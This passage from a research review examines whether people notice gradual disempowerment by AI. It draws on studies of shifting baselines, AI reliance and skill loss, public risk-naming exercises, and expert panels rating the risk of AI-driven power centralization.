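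People who compare the present only with the last few years can also miss how much a loss has grown. Suppose staff in an office make 90% of decisions themselves, and that share falls by 3 percentage points a year. After 10 years it is 60%, and after 20 years it is 30%. Someone who compared each of those levels with the average from two to eight years earlier would see a 15-point drop both times, although the total loss had doubled from 30 points to 60. Moore and colleagues made a similar calculation with 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. The United States warmed greatly over the century in these simulations, yet 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected from recent experience.

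However, the number of posts measures what people choose to mention, and someone may know that winters have changed but find it too obvious to post about. Moore and colleagues also suggest that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires so easily. Many losses of influence are distinct events, such as a round of lay-offs or a new contract, and workers may remember those better than a slow rise in temperature. There is also no particular reason to expect the two-to-eight-year window to apply to workplaces.

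### When people's standards move

A shifting baseline affects what people think is normal, but people can also change what they count as an example of a problem. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening and 84 reviewed proposals for experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the borderline ones.

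Gradual disempowerment would make harms more common, so the most relevant version of the experiment is the one in which blue dots rose from 6% to 50%. The 22 students in that version became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, as software makes more decisions that nobody can appeal, people might stop counting borderline cases as a loss of control, and their reports would then understate the trend. Where a regulator has stopped the worst abuses, people could instead start counting milder cases, which would keep complaints high even though conditions had improved.

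The shift mainly affected ambiguous dots, so workers would probably still recognise a flagrant case. But it appeared even when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer. In another version, with 91 students, they told some to judge consistently, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. On the main measure in the researchers' statistical model, the instruction alone did not reduce the shift. With the money added, the shift was about 30% smaller than with no instruction. Asking workers to keep the same standard from year to year is therefore unlikely to be enough.

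The direction of the shift depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most earlier research, mainly on visual search, found the opposite shift. In those studies, when targets were rare, people became less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, so they missed a larger share of the targets. An employee checking thousands of automated decisions for an occasional bad one may be doing a task more like visual search than like judging dots. Neither kind of experiment is a safe basis for predicting whether workers will raise too many alarms or too few.

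### Teaching citizens to recognise erosion

Explaining a slow change might help people who don't notice it on their own. In *Cracks in the System*, Orosz, Salamon and colleagues tested this in Hungary, where they say democracy has declined for more than a decade through small legal steps. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 1,175 adults who roughly matched the country's regular internet users.

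One group read testimonies and expert comments about how authoritarian rule builds up gradually. Another read about "cracks", which are signs that an authoritarian government is weakening, such as members of the elite defecting or official propaganda losing its effect. A control group read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main idea in their own words, as if to a younger person.

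Participants then rated five statements in the style of an authoritarian leader, judged which of 20 political events suggested that such a regime was unstable, and read about a real Hungarian bill to restrict foreign-funded civil society groups and independent media. The table shows each group's difference from the control group in standard deviations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

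| Measure | Gradual build-up | Cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the authoritarian statements | −0.10 | −0.29* |
| Perceived authoritarian tone | 0.15 | 0.27* |
| Concern about authoritarianism | 0.10 | 0.29* |
| Moral outrage | 0.17* | 0.32* |
| Perceived threat to democracy | 0.13 | 0.30* |
| Recognition of signs that a regime is weakening | 0.03 | 0.28* |
| Agreement with the bill | −0.03 | −0.13 |
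| Negative feelings towards the government | 0.18* | 0.27* |
| Positive feelings towards the groups the bill targeted | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The cracks material sensitised people to authoritarian rhetoric significantly more than the build-up material did, as measured by agreement, concern and perceived threat. Orosz and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The effects of the cracks material were modest. Average agreement with the statements was 2.53 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.82 in the control group. Government and opposition supporters mostly responded alike.

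The researchers suggest that Hungarians had already heard many stories of erosion. They also suggest that such stories can leave people feeling that nothing can be done, while cracks are concrete and surprising. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, so both need a separate test.

It is also unclear whether anyone became better at telling real threats from ordinary politics. All five statements were authoritarian, so a reader who had only become more suspicious of politicians would also have scored higher. The list of 20 events included 13 that were not reliable signs of instability, but the score averaged only the other seven. The researchers took every measurement straight after the reading. Neither exercise significantly changed opinions of the real bill.

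For AI, the weak result for the build-up material is discouraging. A union that gave its members a short account of gradual disempowerment might make them angrier but not much better at spotting it. A checklist of concrete signs could work better, but the Hungarian experiment did not test one.

### Whether AI users notice what they are losing

People who can no longer do a task find it hard to check software that does it for them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the largest, some participants solved fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to it without warning for the last three. They solved 71% of those three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without AI throughout. In a reading test, the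 figures were 76% and 89%.

An earlier experiment on fractions found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but AI had probably helped some weaker participants pass a screening test that similar people in the control group failed. All these effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and nobody yet knows whether they last even a few hours.

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment at the level of individual minds. They also suggest why users might not notice it. When AI finishes tasks in seconds, people's sense of how long a task should take may shift, so that working alone feels harder and they turn to AI again. People who rarely work alone also have few chances to find out what they can do without AI. This is a plausible account of a shifting baseline, but the experiments measured participants' performance, not whether they noticed any change.

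*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring awareness. Over a month, 67 people attended three sessions in which they judged whether news items were real or fake before, during and after a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But when they judged new items right after the conversation, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Yet 18 of the 67 went from doubting that the AI had taught them anything to saying that it had.

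The study has several weaknesses as evidence that people can feel they are learning while they get worse. It had no control group without AI. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance, so much of the larger 15.3-point drop may have been due to tiredness or a reliance on AI that soon wore off. That larger drop is also an average for all 67 people, and the 18 who felt they had learned may not have declined. The grouping of participants is doubtful too, because Rani and colleagues quote one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

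Other users do report a loss. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on chatbots said their abilities were fading, particularly critical thinking, and bystanders said they had seen this in others. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries while they went without language models, and many felt unable to work. A doctoral student interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) had forgotten how to set up a basic data table in the programming language R, and found out only when ChatGPT failed. The student later used the chatbot only as a last resort. In the last two cases, losing access to the tool revealed a dependence that had been easy to overlook.

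However, feeling less capable does not prove that someone is less capable, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out about surveys in which people say they put less effort into critical thinking. AI can also improve unaided skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, with 120 people, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally. There is no evidence covering several years, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

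Researchers could better test awareness by asking people every few months to predict how well they would do without AI, then taking the AI away and comparing their scores with their predictions. If people's scores fell but their predictions didn't, they would be losing skill without noticing.

### Records, thresholds and working without AI

Old records can correct for shifts in people's memory of what was once normal. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, in which climate communication researchers describe their own work, reports that a Princeton undergraduate talked to long-term residents and searched newspaper archives about a local lake. Skating on the lake had declined sharply over the past century, and people felt the loss. The student could use the archives to measure the decline and the conversations to learn why it mattered.

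That discovery led to a 2025 study of how to present slow change. More than 700 people saw a chart of a fictional town's winters, showing either temperatures or whether the lake froze each year. The trends in the two charts were equally strong. People who saw the freezing chart thought climate change had affected the town more, and even thought the temperature had changed more. Charts of real data gave similar results. Dubey reports in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* that the experiments had over 2,000 participants in total, and argues that a yes-or-no chart captures a threshold, where something that used to happen no longer does.

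Workers could keep similar records, such as a weekly yes or no on whether anyone overruled the software. But a yes-or-no record shows a change only if the change crosses the threshold in the question. If staff used to overrule 40 decisions a week and now overrule 5, the answer to "Did anyone overrule the software?" is still yes, while the answer to "Did we overrule it at least 20 times?" changes from yes to no. Workers should choose the threshold before they see the figures, or they could pick the one that makes the change look most dramatic.

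A yes-or-no chart can also mislead people about the cause. In a further experiment with about 400 people, those who saw the freezing chart were more likely to see a sudden shift, and agreed more closely on when it happened, although the change was gradual. Workers who saw such a shift in their own records might blame it on whatever management did that year. Keeping the full figures beside the chart would let someone check whether the change was sudden.

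Written records don't solve the problem that Levari and colleagues found, because people may apply a different standard each time they fill in the form. One remedy would be to keep 50 descriptions of past decisions and mix them, undated, with new ones each year. If the same staff call 30 of the old cases unfair in the first year but only 20 five years later, their standard has moved, and the union can adjust for that when it reads their complaints.

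People's impressions of slow change are easier to check for the climate than for power. Climate researchers can compare them with decades of thermometer readings, but no instrument measures influence. The dot experiments also differ from workplaces because participants judged alone, while workers talk to each other. An older colleague may remind the others how things used to be, or a whole team may come to see the changed conditions as normal.

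Output records can also be misleading. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had chosen to use AI later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, while those who had not used it solved 3.86. Their results with AI had been systematically better than what they could do alone. An employer's productivity figures could therefore keep rising while staff lost the ability to take over from the software. If staff occasionally worked a day without AI and scored their work the same way each time, they would notice this loss much sooner than if they waited for the system to fail.

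## Exercises that ask the public to name AI risks

People who notice a slow change may still not mention it when asked what worries them about AI. Several research teams have asked the public about AI risks through votes, letters and short stories. How often structural risks come up depends heavily on the method, partly because agreeing with a risk that someone else has written down is much easier than thinking of it.

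### A vote on how to make AI safe

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise in which 1,000 Americans, matched to the US population by age, gender, income and region, voted on statements about AI over two weeks in June 2023. The organisation experiments with ways for the public to steer technology. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results.

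Each statement completed a sentence about what the participant wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". Participants saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could add their own. Each statement's score reflected how often it won, so a score of 50 meant it won about as often as it lost.

Organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool and participants wrote 44, but the five highest-scoring statements all came from participants. If authorship made no difference to the scores, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". The next four proposals were sufficient regulation (66), controls on false, hateful and violent content (64), using AI to help people and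 not hurt them (64), and preventing "subversive" uses while making developers more transparent (63).

The organisers may have failed to anticipate what people cared about most. But some of the winning statements are so broad that hardly anyone would vote against them. Participants' statements also entered the vote later than the organisers', so they may have received fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely. The wording of the two least popular statements suggests that participants wrote those too. One was a call to drop regulation and "just let it run wild" (20), and the other was a claim that AI should be as free to speak as people are (33).

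The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. Oversight, public understanding and governance scored highest. Misuse was the highest-ranked specific risk, in fourth place. Most of the structural risks fell into two categories. "Ecosystem", which covered monopolies, power imbalances and arms races, ranked seventh, and "social and economic", which covered jobs, inequality and democracy, ranked ninth.

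It is hard to tell from the votes how many people had structural risks in mind. Someone who votes for more oversight may fear that a few companies are becoming too powerful, or may just want chatbots to make fewer mistakes. One participant complained in a written comment that companies want to join the AI "bandwagon" with "no accountability or safeguards", a concern about incentives that the vote alone would not have revealed.

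### How the organisers shaped the result

The organisers hoped to use the results to design tests of language models, so they wrote their statements about the kinds of harm a model might do, who would be affected, and who should measure the harm and how often. Governance was by far the largest category, with 32 statements. Having more statements does not automatically raise a category's average score, but participants who kept reading about governance may have been more likely to write about it themselves.

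Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant remarks. They also removed statements that the organisers could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", so the vote could not measure how many people would rather not build AI. Moderators kept a statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons, which scored only 35. Very strict proposals may have been unpopular, though some voters may just have disliked the comparison.

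Filtering out risks that nobody can act on is a particular problem for structural risks, which often have no obvious remedy. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) applied a similar filter in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, when they asked laypeople how to reduce the harm that generative AI might do to the news. They took the ten impacts that had scored highest in earlier ratings of severity and other qualities, and a policy expert on the team replaced three of them with impacts that seemed easier to address through policy. The three removed included "opinion monopoly" and "changing job roles".

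Removing opinion monopoly from the list was reasonable for a study of policy, and unemployment and loss of control stayed on it. But anyone who saw only the final ten risks would not know that opinion monopoly had been on the original list. Organisers could avoid this by publishing which risks they remove and why.

### A fear of losing control

Six participants in the 2023 exercise later joined a roundtable with OpenAI. The organisers chose them from the first few volunteers after talking to each for 15 to 30 minutes. One woman said that satellite navigation had left people unable to remember routes, and that she could see herself "falling into that same trap" with ChatGPT and critical thinking.

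Another participant had a broader fear that AI would come to make better decisions than people, that governments and others would rely on it, and that this would "make us lose control over our life". The participant added that this would perhaps be better, but that it was frightening.

The participant's remark closely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues called relative disempowerment more than a year later. In both accounts, institutions adopt AI because it performs well, and people may lose influence even if their lives improve. The participant also named institutions' reliance on AI as a cause. But the remark includes none of the steps by which Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance leads to a lasting loss of influence, and without them it is hard to say what evidence would confirm or refute the fear.

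The idea was already old in 2023. E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* imagined a society helplessly dependent on a machine. The participant may have reached the idea independently or picked it up from a film, but either way, people do not need technical training to express it. One person at a table of six is very weak evidence of how many others share the fear, which representative polls measure better.

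The Collective Intelligence Project grouped both participants' concerns under "overreliance". It recommended measuring how readily users accept false information from AI and studying the long-term effects on their skills. Those studies could detect the dependence that the first participant described, but they would reveal little about whether a government is still accountable to its citizens. Assessing that would require counting how often officials overrule AI advice, or checking whether people can still appeal to a person with the authority to change a decision.

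OpenAI attended the roundtable and sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. In its published response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and noted that it had already discussed the risk in its documentation for GPT-4. It also pointed to its network of outside testers and its grants to ten teams working on democratic input. But it did not commit to a particular test or date, and it did not mention the fear about governments. Since OpenAI already knew about overreliance, its response gives little reason to think that the exercise identified a risk the company would otherwise have missed.

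### Emails to regulators

People who write in their own words have to name risks themselves instead of choosing them from a list. For *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) asked 40 Americans interested in technology to write emails to regulators about facial recognition. Participants had to ask for particular uses to be banned or more widely adopted, and to explain the risks and benefits. The researchers grouped similar phrases into themes and counted the risks they judged realistic.

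The exercise produced 18 risks, with 82 mentions in total. Discrimination came up most often, with 10 mentions. A surveillance culture had 7, government intrusion and control 6, concentrated power 2 and job losses 2. The last four account for 17 of the 82 mentions, about a fifth.

Bogucka and colleagues classified 11 of the 18 risks as systemic, a broader category than "structural". It includes discrimination caused by biased design, which a developer might fix without changing who holds power. They also concluded that participants "barely addressed" technical risks and risks from how people interact with the software. This is too strong, since 30 of the 82 mentions in their table were of those risks, including 6 of mistaken identity and 6 of data security.

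Small counts also depend on how the researchers interpret a sentence. They give two quotations under concentrated power. In one, the writer says it seemed unjust to give such power to any company. The other is an objection to anyone having so much information, which could equally be a complaint about privacy. The topic of the emails affects the counts too. Facial recognition is largely a technology for identifying and watching people, so surveillance was almost certain to come up. People writing about automated hiring would probably have said more about jobs.

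### Stories about the future

In scenario writing, people imagine a plausible future, often as a short story. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, trace the method to military planning in the 1950s and stress that it is meant to explore possible futures, not predict them. A story can therefore show what its writer considers plausible, but it can't be judged correct or incorrect as a warning.

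Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked EU residents to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news within five years. They analysed 119 stories by 35 news consumers, 41 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 IT workers. Two researchers separately coded the same 30 stories and combined their categories. One of them then coded the rest.

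Nearly every story described worse journalism, and misinformation was also very common. Job loss was among the most frequent themes. Few stories were about losing autonomy, and none of those came from content creators. The table shows which groups mentioned some of the more structural impacts at least once.

| Impact | News consumers | Content creators | Technology workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
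| Stronger competition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lost revenue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unemployment on a larger scale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opinion monopoly | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control over AI | No | No | Yes |
| Political consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The content creators, who had the most direct stake in newsroom jobs, wrote about individuals losing work and news organisations losing money. They did not write about wider unemployment or a monopoly over opinion, though members of other groups did. This fits the worry that people close to a problem may see its local effects better than its scale. The evidence is weak because, in groups of about 40, a single story could change whether a group counted as mentioning a risk.

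The stories offer more encouraging evidence that people think about structural causes. Some writers blamed the harm on malicious characters, some on people who had not thought ahead, and others on economic competition, such as news organisations that adopt AI to cut costs and then publish unchecked articles. These explanations correspond closely to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories of misuse, accident and structure, although the instructions never mentioned these categories. In one story, a journalist knows that the AI may be unreliable and must decide whether to use it anyway to save time, a pressure that a more careful journalist would also face.

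The instructions did shape the stories in other ways. They listed accuracy, attribution and bias as problems with generative AI, and accuracy became one of the most common concerns. They also listed characters to consider, including advertisers and social media platforms.

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked a more neutral question. Their 106 American participants could write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots, on individuals or on society. Only 26 stories (24.5%) described bad effects on society, while 40 described bad effects on individuals and 47 described good ones. The word "personal" may have encouraged participants to focus on individuals, and about half the stories were set in people's private lives.

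Some of those 26 stories described chatbots replacing workers on a large scale, and often linked this to society's growing dependence on a few big technology companies. So at least some laypeople saw job loss and power concentration as parts of one process, as Kulveit and colleagues do.

People with less power were not clearly more pessimistic. Among white participants, 59% described bad effects, compared with 44% of other participants. This conflicts with the simplest reading of standpoint theory, but the sample was small, the researchers call their analysis exploratory, and a survey of individuals records social locations, not standpoints.

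### How the question changes the answer

The most direct evidence on the effect of wording comes from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. The survey first asked everyone for their opinions of generative AI and its impact. Each person then read one of 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half the versions described only the situation and asked what could go wrong, while the others also described a failure. Everyone then suggested a possible consequence.

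When asked about AI's impact in general, 42.9% of participants gave only positive answers. Those who mentioned risks mostly named problems for society. Job losses came up in 12.8% of answers, environmental damage in 11.6%, and loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%.

The specific situations produced a wider range of worries, but also more personal ones. People who imagined cooking for a friend with a nut allergy worried about injury, while those who imagined preparing a trivia quiz worried about wasted time and false beliefs. Li and colleagues had designed both situations to illustrate the same failure of common sense in AI. People named much the same risks whether or not they had read about that failure, so the situation seems to have affected their answers more than the technical cause did.

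In most of the 24 situations, the participant was a chatbot user. None involved an employer using AI to set the participant's hours, or a public office using it to decide a benefit claim. People thinking about a recipe are unlikely to mention lost bargaining power, so we can infer very little from its absence in their answers.

The survey also shows that a catalogue of incidents is a poor checklist for structural risks. Li and colleagues based their questions on failures in public reports of AI incidents. They left out AI's heavy use of resources because it rarely shows up in a single interaction, yet more than a tenth of participants raised environmental damage. A gradual shift of power would also rarely show up in a single interaction, so to find out whether people see it, researchers would need to ask about changes over several years.

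The order of the questions probably also matters. If people read about a faulty recipe first, they may answer a later question about society by talking about faulty recipes. Li and colleagues avoided this by asking for general opinions before presenting any situation. An exercise on structural risk could do the same and then ask about the participant's own workplace. This would separate the risks people think of unprompted from those they recall with some help.

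### Comparisons with experts

None of these studies properly tested whether experts given the same tasks would have named more structural risks, or different ones, although several made partial comparisons.

Kieslich and colleagues compared the news stories with published expert frameworks for language models and image generators. The stories included economic pressure on people in the media and the resulting moral trade-offs, which the frameworks did not. They left out the environmental harms of AI, which experts had identified. The researchers attribute this omission partly to their own instructions, which directed attention to the news.

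The claim that laypeople added economic pressure needs qualifying. Expert workshops described in the same paper had already named the general problems, listing "labor and creativity" and "concentration of authority" among the effects of generative AI, though the laypeople's stories went into more detail about life in a newsroom.

Environmental damage appeared in none of the 119 European stories from 2023, but in 11.6% of the American answers from 2025. Li and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have raised awareness. The two studies used different questions in different places, so they can't be used to measure a trend. Still, it seems more likely that the public learned of this risk from experts and journalists than that the public spotted it first.

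In the facial recognition study, Bogucka and colleagues used a language model to expand the participants' 22 uses of the technology to 138 and to suggest risks for each. Reviewers accepted 93% of those risks as correct. This shows that software can produce a longer list quickly. The study did not collect a list from experts, and it does not show that experts would have written the longer list or that this list contains the risks that matter most.

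The American chatbot survey used eight experts only to check what each situation illustrated. Four experts reviewed each of the 24 situations, and at least three agreed with the researchers' explanation in 21 of them. Even specialists sometimes disagreed about the cause of a short, simple failure, and they would find it much harder to agree on the causes of a change in who holds power.

The three groups in the European news study followed nearly the same instructions, so comparing them is fairer. Technology workers paid more attention to security and technical fixes, while content creators focused more on the quality of journalism. But technology workers are not necessarily experts on AI risk. A better comparison would give labour economists, AI safety researchers and newsroom staff the same question and equal time to answer it, and have reviewers judge the answers without knowing who wrote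 them.

### What participants knew and what they blamed

These exercises are a weak test of whether people have evidence about AI risks that regulators lack, because most recruited the general public instead of people who live or work under a particular AI system. Someone with no special experience of facial recognition can repeat a sensible worry from the news but can't give a regulator new evidence. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that all three of their groups mentioned jobs and disinformation because both were already prominent in public debate.

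The woman at the roundtable came closer to giving first-hand evidence because she described a change in her own thinking, though she was still reporting an impression. A content creator could offer something easier to check, such as the month when an editor stopped paying for fact-checking, but people asked to write fiction don't need to include that kind of detail.

Another difficulty is that participants recruited online may use AI to write their responses. Kieslich and colleagues removed 17 of their 156 original stories because of signs that AI might have written them. In the chatbot study, they contacted 16 of 135 participants over similar suspicions, and 14 withdrew. An AI-written story might describe power concentration well by drawing on published research, and the researchers would then mistake experts' ideas for the public's. In-person interviews, or questions about events that others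 can confirm, would reduce the problem.

Participants were better at attributing risks to pressures they could picture than to decisions made out of their sight. They could explain why a struggling newspaper might publish unchecked articles. But in the American survey, few people mentioned how companies collect data or whether they disclose a model's limits. People who did not use generative AI raised data collection more often than users did, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties". Since 93% of the sample used such tools, it included few people who had refused them. An exercise that recruits mainly enthusiastic users could miss some of the sharpest criticism of companies' behavior.

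Some of the most revealing remarks about power came when Li and colleagues asked participants who should deal with AI's harms. In response, 48.9% named governments or regulators and 46.7% named AI companies, while few named researchers or auditors. One participant considered a council of scientists and programmers, but doubted it would work because "the tech industry has free range to just run right over consumers". Regulators interested in structural risks might therefore learn more by asking the public which people or institutions could fix a problem, and what stops them, than by asking for a list of risks.

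## Public opinion surveys compared with expert panels

If the public notices structural risks that experts miss, some risks should worry the public but rank low among experts. The open-ended exercises could not test this, because nobody gave experts the same tasks. Comparing opinion polls with expert panels is a rougher test, but it covers many more people. The answer depends on which experts are included. Specialists in AI risk rank power concentration among the worst dangers, while authors and speakers at AI conferences are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on work.

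### How 272 experts rated power and jobs

The most detailed expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They estimated how much harm 24 risks could cause by 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about.

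For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 18 points on the top level meant estimating an 18% chance of catastrophe within five years. The researchers' examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then assuming they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the panel's average estimates for the four risks it rated most severe.

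| Risk | Chance of catastrophe on current practice | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

"Power centralization" is the study's term for power and resources gathering among those who own or have access to powerful AI. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. Both are structural risks, as is "inequality and unemployment", which also had an 11% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. Only five risks, including this one and power centralization, stayed above 10%. The paper's main text gives no intervals for the estimates with mitigations.

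Experts expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics, but by only about two-fifths for power centralization. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

The intervals overlap so much that the order of these risks means little. The estimates also came from fairly small groups, since only 80 experts said they had expertise in power centralization and 66 in inequality and unemployment. People who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do, but the full group of experts clearly did not neglect power centralization either. When all of them chose up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone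 had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

The study's 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment refers to a threshold far below a permanent loss of human influence. If a million people each lost $50,000 a year in pay for two years, the total would be $100 billion. The researchers' scale described financial losses of that size or more as "economic collapse", which is a poor label for such a small share of the world economy. An expert who relied on the dollar figure would probably give a much higher estimate than one who relied on the label. The researchers also concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

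The estimates are experts' beliefs, since nobody can count how often AI has concentrated power catastrophically. The researchers report more disagreement about power centralization than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. They add that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 95% intervals show roughly how far the average might move with a different set of similar experts, so they do not account for this tendency or measure how wrong all of those experts might be.

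Other features of the study could have made the estimates too low. The researchers warn that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top of the scale than a gradual social change doing so. Five years is also short for a process that could take decades. "Loss of human agency", the category closest to gradual disempowerment, was not among the five risks that stayed above 10%, though its definition also covers weakening mental abilities.

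Most of the panel came from rich countries and research institutions. Among experts who gave their region, 43% were in North America, 36% were in Europe, and only two people were in Africa. About 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. A summary of the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes participants as risk managers at large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers. It doesn't mention trade unions.

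The panel judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned them at most moderate responsibility for addressing them. One expert argued that affected people lack the leverage to reduce the risks. The researchers did not ask who would notice a risk first, so these judgments are not evidence that affected people are bad at noticing risks.

### Foreign policy experts and local officials

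Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed experts from its membership and a network of foreign policy institutes. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. Respondents' top concerns were job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture by powerful AI companies.

However, the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, listed only four answers to the question of where institutions' failure to keep up with AI would most likely cause instability. Three were these top concerns, and the fourth was courts that cannot handle harms from AI. Respondents could also write in another answer. The result shows that experts recognise regulatory capture as a serious risk, but not how many would have named it unprompted.

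Almost 70% of the experts in the CFR survey chose AI labs and large technology firms as the kind of nonstate actor most likely to gain leverage from AI. The alternatives were armed groups, criminal networks and civil society, so this is not very surprising. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal describe the result as a belief that labs will be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, but respondents were asked only which kind was most likely to gain leverage. The finding that 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage relative to states is more informative.

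These experts disagreed about whether the ability to build the most advanced AI will itself be concentrated. 46% expected only a few actors to have it by 2035 and 54% expected it to spread widely, with few people in between. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with only 32% of those aged 65 or over. The sample was old and overwhelmingly North American. Giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall share expecting concentration only to about 49%.

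Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Asked about 2025–2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 53% expected it to threaten US democracy and 48% expected it to reduce jobs in their area. But 52% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and a fifth answered "don't know" about its effect on local inequality, so many of these officials may have had the same general impressions as the public.

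### Where the public is more worried

The public and AI researchers differ most about work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, compares 2024 Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| View of AI over the next 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
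| Good for the economy | 21% | 69% |
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| More jobs | 5% | 19% |

Public concern has probably grown since then. In 2026, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, according to Gallup.

This survey result is the best polling evidence that the public takes a structural risk more seriously than technical experts do. Researchers may be more optimistic because AI has been good for their own careers, though the survey did not test this. Even so, twice as many researchers expected fewer jobs as expected more. The Delphi panel, whose members specialise in AI's harms, also kept inequality and unemployment among its five most persistent catastrophic risks. The public can therefore seem more far-sighted than people who develop AI, but not more so than people who study its dangers.

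The public's pessimism about jobs does not seem to come from expecting faster technical progress. Stanford HAI also reports that, across 68 forecasts, experts consistently expected faster progress than the public did. The public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with only 10% of US work hours by 2030. People may think that employers will cut jobs even with modest technology, or they may never have compared their views on jobs with their views on technical progress. Different people answered the two surveys, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

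### Asking who has the power

Relatively few polls include direct questions about power, and their results vary widely. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans think "Big Tech" companies and their chief executives have too much power. The Little Tech Association, a group of about 200 technology companies with an interest in that answer, paid for the poll. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) describes a poll of 1,048 US adults by the research company Morning Consult, in which only 30% agreed that AI companies have too much influence.

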